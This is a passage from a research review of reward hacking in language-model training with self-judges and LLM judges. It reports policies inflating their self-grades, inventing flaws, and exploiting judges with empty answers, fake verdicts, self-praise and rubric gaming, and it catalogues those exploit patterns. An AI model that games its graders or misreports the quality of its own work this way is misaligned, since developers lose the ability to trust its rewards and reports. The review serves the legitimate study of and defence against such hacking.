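- They also train it on *replay examples*, taken from the policy's recent responses. The judge's own votes supply the labels, and an item counts as satisfied if at least 75% of votes are "Yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are.
- The judge votes several times on each item, which reduces random error in the reward.
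- A penalty lowers the judge's rate of "Yes" votes on responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

They tested combinations of these for 100 steps each:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Gold examples, three votes and a strong penalty | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| Replay examples added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

Each change after the first version makes a difference of only about four prompts out of 541, so the changes' order of importance is uncertain. All four trained versions include gold examples and some penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. The runs lasted 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they show that a shared judge can help for that long but not that the safeguards would keep working for 400 steps.

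An outside judge helped much more. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge, the policy reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. With the rule-checking program as the judge, it reached 88.9% after 500. The stabilized judge also depends on outside information, because the gold examples have true labels.

### When training rewards the grade itself

In the experiments above, the judge became lenient as a by-product of training the policy. Africa and Ting (2025) created a more direct incentive for leniency in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. Their models wrote an answer and then a grade for it, and training reinforced both.

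One paper proves that if full marks are always available and honest work earns less than full marks on average, a model maximizes its reward by awarding itself full marks every time, whatever the quality of its answer. A model whose honest work would average 0.8 loses an average of 0.2 in reward per round by grading itself fairly.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In the first, the models gave no grade and an outside measure set the reward. In the second, they graded themselves, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the third, their own grade was the reward. The tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles.

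The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's own grade set the reward, its grades approached the maximum while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under the outside reward. Grade inflation, the average grade minus average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews. When the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

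Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make manipulation more attractive. Part of the difference arises because inflation, like the judge–truth gap, cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small on an easy task. Accuracy on summaries was also measured by word overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score near one. A model that gave a decent summary 0.75 would therefore look badly overconfident. The fall in accuracy from 0.20 to 0.05 is thus better evidence of harm than the inflation figure.

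Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and exploit the grade at the same time. But when the grade is the whole reward, training favors right answers only while the model grades them higher than wrong ones, and it stops doing so once every answer gets full marks. A developer can remove the direct incentive to inflate grades by leaving the grade out of the update, as Chen and Pan did with their judge's score, but the judge may still change through the shared weights.

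### Kimi K2: refreshing the judge on checkable tasks

Developers have used changing judges in much larger systems. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes one in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), which covers a model with about a trillion parameters. For maths, code and similar tasks, the reward came mostly from automatic checks. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own responses using written rubrics.

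Moonshot first trained the model as a judge on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks. This gives the judge a steady supply of reliable labels, but only on tasks where a program could have supplied the reward anyway. The method relies on the model becoming a better judge of stories and advice as it becomes a stricter judge of maths and code.

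Two of the rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. A response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good response. The second rule would exclude the empty assurances that Rentschler and Roberts's policy learned to write. *Kimi K2* acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. A policy trained under these rules may therefore still win some approval by sounding confident.

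### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the judge's criticisms

Mathematical proofs are harder to judge than sums because a proof may have no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, or 0 if they were fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to describe the problems in a proof and predict its score.

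The verifier's training reward depended on the score it gave, so it could earn the reward by correctly marking down a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier checks whether the flaws the verifier describes are real and justify the score. After they added its rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

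The policy had a similar weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The final reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the policy's assessment of it. If the written assessment is otherwise sound, the rewards are:

| Verifier's verdict on the proof | Policy's own verdict | Reward |
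|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0.00 |

The model receives more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and the most for a correct proof. This is the reverse of Africa and Ting's setup, which always rewarded a high grade. The incentive still depends on the verifier, because a flawed proof can earn the full reward if the verifier mistakes it for a correct one.

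Shao and colleagues tested the finished model, which both writes and checks proofs, with a large search. For each competition problem, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own proof. A search this large gives a weak judge many chances to approve a bad proof, so these grades are good evidence that this judge was hard to fool.

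### What the developers' reports can show

Both technical reports show that developers took the problem seriously enough to build safeguards into large training runs. Shao and colleagues also observed the policy's false claims of correctness directly. Neither report describes a second run with one safeguard removed and everything else unchanged, so it is unclear how much damage would have occurred without the safeguards. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on users' votes, which supports the training recipe as a whole but not any particular part of it.

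The rise in meta-verifier scores from 0.85 to 0.96 in DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to a direct comparison. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the measurement, so some of the increase could reflect criticisms that scored higher without being better. The mathematicians' grades don't have this problem, because the mathematicians took no part in the search.

### Can the judge stay ahead?

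A judge does not reliably improve just because the policy does. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes experiments that trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve maths problems or to judge their own solutions. Both kinds of training used true labels. The table gives their accuracy when they then judged another model's solutions:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
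|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| 3B | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 7B | 64% | 69% | 70% |

Training the models to solve problems improved the largest model's judgment, had no effect on the smallest model's and worsened the middle one's. Training them to judge improved their judgment more reliably and also taught them to solve problems. Across six maths tests, the models trained only to judge averaged within two percentage points of those trained to solve, and the 7B model did so with about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised its average from 38.9% to 40.3%. Keeping the judge up to date therefore need not make the policy worse, provided that true labels are available.

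In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for a changing judge in open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on human and AI preferences, checkable problems and open-ended instructions. The model graded its own responses to the instructions, but only after 100 steps of training on the other two kinds of data. The trained model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by GPT-4o, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against a separate, frozen reward model.

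They also report that the model became a better judge than that reward model. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, the model scored 85.2 and the reward model 83.6. However, the version that scored 85.2 was trained without open-ended instructions, so it never learned from its own grades. A version that learned from its own grades, but was trained without checkable problems, scored 84.7. These results suggest that self-grading doesn't necessarily ruin a judge that keeps receiving preference labels, but they don't suggest that self-grading improves it.

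Without preference data, training raised the judge's score only from 57.2 to 62.4. Checkable problems and the model's own grades were a poor replacement for labels on the kind of judgment the test required. This gives reason to doubt how far Kimi K2's updates on maths and code could improve its judgment of writing, although Moonshot had first trained its judge on preference data.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closest to a judge that keeps up with the model without new human labels. In its last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure labeled the proofs instead of experts. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every criticism. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof received the low score that came with them, and if it found no valid criticism, the proof received full marks. Shao and colleagues report that these labels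 agreed well with experts' judgments.

Chen and Pan's judge also learned from its own labels, and it deteriorated. The procedure for proofs puts much more work into each label than into an ordinary verdict, so it can catch an error that the verifier detects only occasionally. Its two judges also began with expert labels. But if the verifier misses a certain kind of error every time, a proof with that error receives full marks, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

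## Audits that ask which of a judge's errors training will find

Any judge accepts some wrong answers, but a policy trained on its verdicts learns to exploit only a few kinds of these errors. If developers could predict which kinds, they could repair or replace the judge before training starts.

### Testing judges with empty answers

A simple audit gives the judge answers that cannot be right and counts how many it accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran one after a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The researchers tested several judges on five sets of questions with ten such empty answers, including a blank space and a lone colon. The judges saw the correct answer, so they only had to compare the two. On average, Qwen2.5-72B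 accepted 67% of the empty answers, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%.

Fine-tuning can remove this flaw. Zhao and colleagues trained judges on graded answers that included 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong, and these judges accepted fewer than 1% of the empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that newer models vary. Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the empty answers tested, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems but hardly any of the others.

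A judge can fail this kind of test without being exploited in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) used a small DeepSeek model as a judge. It accepted stray symbols in 24% of tests, but the policy trained on its verdicts never exploited this. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the policy was earning rewards for single symbols and gibberish, and its true accuracy fell.

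### Multiplying two rates

A policy cannot learn to exploit a flaw until it writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two rates that a developer can measure before training. *Propensity* is the share of the starting policy's answers that show a given pattern, and the other rate is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. Their training steps use 256 answers each, so the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start is

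exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

If 2.1% of answers show a pattern and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, its exposure is 3.3.

The study covers 14 families of exploit, 13 from Huang, Zeng and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Four have almost no content: a stray symbol, random characters, a bare "True" and an opener. Three assert that the answer is correct by claiming authority, giving an empty explanation or saying so in another language. Five contain a ready-made verdict, which may be repeated, presented as the result of careful analysis, written in look-alike letters, or wrapped in LaTeX or HTML. The last two are a fake system message and a command to the judge. Lyu and colleagues chose one string from each family and measured how often each judge accepted it on 471 maths problems, again showing the judge the correct answer.

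Only 19 of the 174,760 answers from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell into any of the 14 families of exploits. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that every family appeared at every share and its frequency did not depend on how readily the judge accepted it. They then measured propensity on 4,000 new answers for each set of problems and recorded their predictions.

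Training lasted 300 steps, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. Twenty-four runs used four judges, with 12 runs on hard problems and 12 on easy ones. Nine more runs used three held-out judges on hard problems, and three runs started from a policy without seeded exploits. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

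### How well the score predicted exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 of these 36 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure was always exploited first. Lyu and colleagues then ran six more tests with only two patterns, seeded in a total of 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the patterns so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates.

| Score before training | First exploit named, 12 main runs | First exploit named, 6 two-pattern runs | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
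|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 97% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 94% |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 85% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, where ranking the judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance. In two of the two-pattern runs, the policy initially wrote fake system messages more often than empty explanations, but it exploited the explanations first because the judge accepted them three times as often.

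Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure about halved the number of steps this took, and in all six two-pattern runs exploitation began within the forecast range. With the first four judges, the policy never exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92. That threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges. In the five of those runs where it occurred, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

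All the exploitation took place on hard problems. The training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, so a reward counts for more when few other answers earn one. The judges accepted about a fifth of early answers to hard problems and about two thirds of early answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

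Training makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. Once the first exploit fills most groups, that average is high, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace the first. A second pattern did this in three of the six two-pattern runs. Propensity therefore helps determine which exploit comes first, but the judge's acceptance rate matters more for which exploits come later.

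In each of four repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy exploited another. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, the next exploit began only 10 or 20 steps later than the original one had.

These results come from one small policy, and the 12 main runs with exploitation share only three starting points. The seeding also guaranteed that propensity would vary. Without it, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every exploit, and the three unseeded runs showed no exploitation. But the larger policy that Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained found similar exploits without seeding, so low initial exposure may only delay exploitation.

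A self-verifier could have higher exposure than a separate judge with the same average rates, because a model may readily accept the patterns it often writes. Suppose a policy writes one pattern in 4% of answers and another in 0.4%, and its judge accepts one of them 90% of the time and the other 10%. Together, the two patterns earn 9.3 rewards per step if the judge accepts the common one 90% of the time, but only 1.9 if it accepts the rare one 90% of the time.

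### Errors that occur without seeding

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, applied a similar audit to existing errors in a set of programming tests. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed a much larger set. This share predicted which tasks would produce false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the others.

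The false rewards did not become more common over 400 steps, and the final model was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the larger set of tests. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a right one that passes, so the reward does not favor the wrong one. An audit can therefore show where a verifier will make mistakes without showing how much harm they will do.

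A flaw can also become more common because it accompanies good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score for one chosen feature, such as certain words or a format. In two of eight settings the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature. In the other six, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In those cases, rewarding good answers would also have made the feature more common.

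Exposure is less reliable for comparing different training runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. A policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach a 50% cheating rate. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing. Lyu and colleagues avoided most of this variation by ranking patterns within a single run.

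### Reach in best-of-N

An error matters when the policy can reach it and the judge rewards it. In best-of-N, a larger N lets the search find rarer answers. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy wrote one of the 14 exploits about once in 9,200 answers, so a search over eight answers would include an exploit on about one question in 1,150. The chance of including one rises to about 10% with 1,000 answers and about 66% with 10,000. If exploits earn the top score, as the misleading answers did with the three-band judge, a search that draws one will nearly always return an exploit.

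Reinforcement learning also samples many answers, 76,800 in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Unlike best-of-N, it makes an exploit more frequent each time the exploit earns an above-average reward. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per problem could make widespread cheating start earlier, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

### Errors that spread to new questions

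A policy may learn an error on its training questions without repeating it elsewhere. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study which errors spread beyond the training questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept.

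Gains from wrongly accepted answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to its choices. After a model was trained against it, the grader accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but still only 35% of its wrong answers to new ones. The model had memorized which wrong answers to the training questions earned a reward.

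Rejections that followed a pattern spread much further. At their default settings, the judges accepted too many answers for a model to learn when to abstain, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. The stricter judges often rejected correct capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. The training set contained only 12 such questions that Llama answered correctly, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions outside the training set about former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

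To confirm the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those 12. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The model can recognize when a new question is about a former state and apply what it learned, whereas random rejections have no such shared feature. When the judges accepted only 35% of answers, Llama even refused most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

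Wrongly accepted answers can spread for the same reason. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The spread depends on whether the model can recognize the pattern, either in the question or in the form of its answer.

The blind spot remained when Yue and Vance used an equally strict majority vote of five judges. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges tended to doubt the same answers, much as judges from several families accepted the same wrong answers in Zhou's self-play experiments. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the loss. To find it, a developer would have to count the judge's rejections of correct answers separately for each kind of question, because an audit of false acceptances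 would miss them.

### The model's own vote compared with an answer key

Yue and Vance also trained models without a judge or labels. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

On new questions, scored from 0 to 100, models trained on this vote averaged 0.2 points below models trained on the real answer key (95% confidence interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The vote-trained models also kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. The vote labels stayed fixed throughout training, which removes one cause of the collapses seen in other majority-vote training. A KL penalty also kept the models close to their starting point.

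The vote did so well partly because training on the answer key taught the models little that carried over to new questions. Training on the key corrected only about 0.4 more answers per hundred than the vote did. The models mainly learned to abstain where their own samples would have disagreed. On one of the three datasets, the key also marked more than a third of correct answers wrong because their wording did not match, and Llama ended up slightly worse than before training.

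Outside knowledge still helped somewhat. Compared with models trained on their own vote, models judged by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher, and models whose judge saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. The vote also worked well only when the model's confidence was reasonably accurate. On one dataset, Qwen's answers were right only half the time when 29 of 32 samples agreed. With an agreement threshold of 20, it learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 fixed this, but finding the right value requires a sample of labelled questions.

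### Flaws that nobody has listed

Audits that test a list of exploits can miss flaws that aren't on it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against frozen judges that did not see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about four percentage points. The exploits were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

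Wang found that judges that better separated right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later, with a correlation of −0.69 over 12 policy-judge pairings. Lyu and colleagues, however, found that accuracy was a poor guide. The results probably differ because Lyu and colleagues' exploits looked nothing like the ordinary answers used to measure accuracy, while Wang's were ordinary wrong answers. Wang also looked for a better predictor among eight candidates, but a blind test on only three new judges was inconclusive.

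Developers can extend a list of known exploits by searching automatically for phrases with similar meanings. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" as an answer to 16% of GSM8K problems. Such a search is unlikely to find a new kind of flaw. Developers can also repeat the audit during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a warning signal that rises about 40 steps before reward hacking does, but its probes also start from known examples of hacks.

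A developer can look for flaws without a prepared list by sampling the policy's answers and examining the wrong ones that the judge accepts. This finds only flaws common enough to appear in the sample. If a pattern is absent from 4,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 0.075% (the 95% upper confidence bound), and at that rate it would appear about 58 times in a training run of 76,800 answers. The developer also needs an independent way to tell which of the accepted answers are wrong.

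## Evidence from tasks without an answer key

Essays, refusals and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers need a proxy for true quality. They have used human ratings, verdicts from other models, and tests kept out of training. Every proxy has errors too, so when it disagrees with the training judge, either may be wrong.

### Harmlessness judged by written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without human labels of harm. They gave prompts designed to provoke harmful answers to a model trained only to be helpful. The model criticized and then rewrote each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers to produce the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

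In the second stage, the policy generated two responses to each prompt. A feedback model received both, along with a multiple-choice question such as which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label for each pair. A reward model was then trained on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

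This is the model's own judgment only in a loose sense. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model without the policy's later training, but when it reasoned step by step before choosing, it was the helpful model from the first stage. Both came from the same Anthropic series as the policy, so they probably shared many of its misconceptions. But people wrote the principles and supplied all the helpfulness labels, and the policy's reward came from a separate network that only imitated the feedback model's choices.

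Crowdworkers' comparisons took the place of an answer key. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm. But with too much training, the policy became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Bai and colleagues identified this as an instance of Goodhart's law. They noticed it by reading replies and did not measure when it began. Both behaviors could plausibly win comparisons about harm, since the firmer or kinder of two replies tends to look safer.

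Bai and colleagues tried several remedies, again judging the results mostly by eye. They reworded the principles to discourage accusatory replies, and using all 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one. Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than using all-or-nothing labels. However, step-by-step reasoning pushed those probabilities close to 0% or 100%, because the reasoning usually picked the better reply before the model answered, so they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

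A standard reward model learns a score difference equal to the log odds of the label. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6, and a label of 0.60 to only 0.4. The limit keeps the direction of every preference but greatly reduces the reward for being extreme. It also reduces the influence of the harm labels relative to the helpfulness labels, which may explain part of the improvement.

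The crowdworkers' verdicts depended on their instructions. In earlier work they had picked the less harmful response, which favoured evasive replies like "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a reply that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness ratings of a model trained on the older human labels then fell late in training, probably because the model was growing more evasive, which the new instructions discouraged.

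### Essays edited for the model's own approval

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a true self-verifier without any training. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4. As ground truth, they used ratings from 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds, who followed the same rubric as the model. Three annotators rated each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

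GPT-3.5's scores for its edited essays rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The two sets of ratings agreed most on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one round or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but the human ratings of those essays improved in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The original judge's scores were therefore inflated because it had seen the conversation, not because the edited essays had become persuasive in themselves. The answers in Zhou's training experiments, by contrast, also convinced judges from other model families.

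The gap between the model's scores and the human ratings seemed to depend on how much history the author and judge shared. The gap was clear when both saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three shared rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers, but with only 23 starting essays in each condition, a smaller gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Using a fresh judge for every round would be a simple precaution, but it would not remove mistakes that the judge makes without any history.

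### Rubrics in medicine and science

A rubric, like the checklists used to train Command R7B, splits a judgment of quality into many small criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. Both training judges were separate models from the policy. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

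The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Under the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
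|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

The share can rise because fewer real gains remain, even if the policy isn't finding more errors to exploit. HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, gives clearer evidence of harm. When the policy was trained with the weaker judge, its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the stronger judge it was still improving at the end of training.

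Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- In 36% of cases, the answer covered only part of what the criterion required.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer had left unstated.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related but different point, or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The types may therefore reflect a general difficulty in marking against a rubric. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions used for this classification and was also one of the panel's judges, so any criterion it misread would have been counted as the training judge's error.

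### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still favour a worse answer. The three panel members compared the medical policy trained under the stronger judge with the starting policy. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the *starting* policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, their ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

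| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for covering particular points and one for making no false claims. A short, accurate answer that covers four points scores 5 out of 10, while a longer answer that covers six points but includes a false claim scores 6. In the experiment, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

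Using the stronger judge instead of the weaker one still reduced the overall decline, from 2.3 points to about 1 point in medicine and from 1.7 points to 0.3 in science. But a more accurate judge cannot penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. HealthBench did not detect the problem either, because its rubrics give 76% of their weight to what an answer contains. The trained policy could therefore improve on that test while its answers became less accurate and less relevant.

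The verdicts without a rubric are also only a proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel of models against human experts on individual criteria, but not on overall preferences. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so a simple bias is less likely to explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones here. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

They also found a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write as though it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very near it. The signal may have stayed informative because training did not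 reward it. But it could not detect what the rubric left out. Under the stronger judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end of training, even though the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the starting policy.

Only some of the proposed repairs could fix such omissions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, so the rubric keeps changing. This makes any single criterion harder to exploit but does not add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training begins.

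### A frozen self-judge that helped

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy as the judge and got better results. Their policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote plans for research goals taken from published papers. For each goal, another model had extracted ten criteria from the paper, and only the judge could see them. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines and listed any violations, such as an overlooked flaw or a weak rationale. A criterion counted as met only if the judge listed no violations.

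Machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained policy's plan to the starting policy's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the extracted criteria. In early runs, training made the plans much longer, so Goel and colleagues penalized any final plan that exceeded a fixed length.

The length limit and the guidelines against flaws address two of the weaknesses that Mahmoud and colleagues found, although no experiment isolates their effect on the experts' preferences. The judge also had information from the papers that the policy lacked, so the improvement did not come from self-judgment alone. Nobody carried out the plans, so the evaluation relied on experts' opinions of how well they would work.

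### Outputs that praise themselves

Some tasks have an answer key for only part of the output. For example, the software simulators in *Qwen-AgentWorld* predict what a terminal will print after a command. Recorded responses exist, but the simulators can't reproduce details such as timestamps exactly, so a language-model judge scored the predictions for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. A real program might print a similar line, so this self-praise is hard to filter out.

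The developers mixed the rule-based check with the judge's score in a ratio of one to nine. They also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, so that praise does not raise the score in those cases, and they removed the policy's reasoning before the judge saw the prediction. The rule-based check works only for data that comes with checking code. For an essay or a piece of advice, a developer would have to rely on an instruction to the judge, like Kimi K2's rubric against responses that explain their own merits.

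Wang and colleagues measured what self-praise can cost by making it one of the features for which their judge gave the policy, Qwen3-4B, a bonus. The judge's score without the bonus stood in for true quality during training, and they tested the finished policies on separate benchmarks:

| Training task and benchmark | Before training | Normal judge | Judge with self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
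| Health questions: HealthBench | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions: instruction test | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Following instructions: Arena-Hard | 10.3 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Each self-praising policy scored worse than before training on the benchmark closest to its training task. But the policy trained on instructions showed no such decline on Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of responses, and even did better there than the normally trained policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that some learned habits happen to match what the Arena-Hard judge prefers. A judge from outside the training run can therefore miss the fault that a developer is looking for.

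### Training on the test

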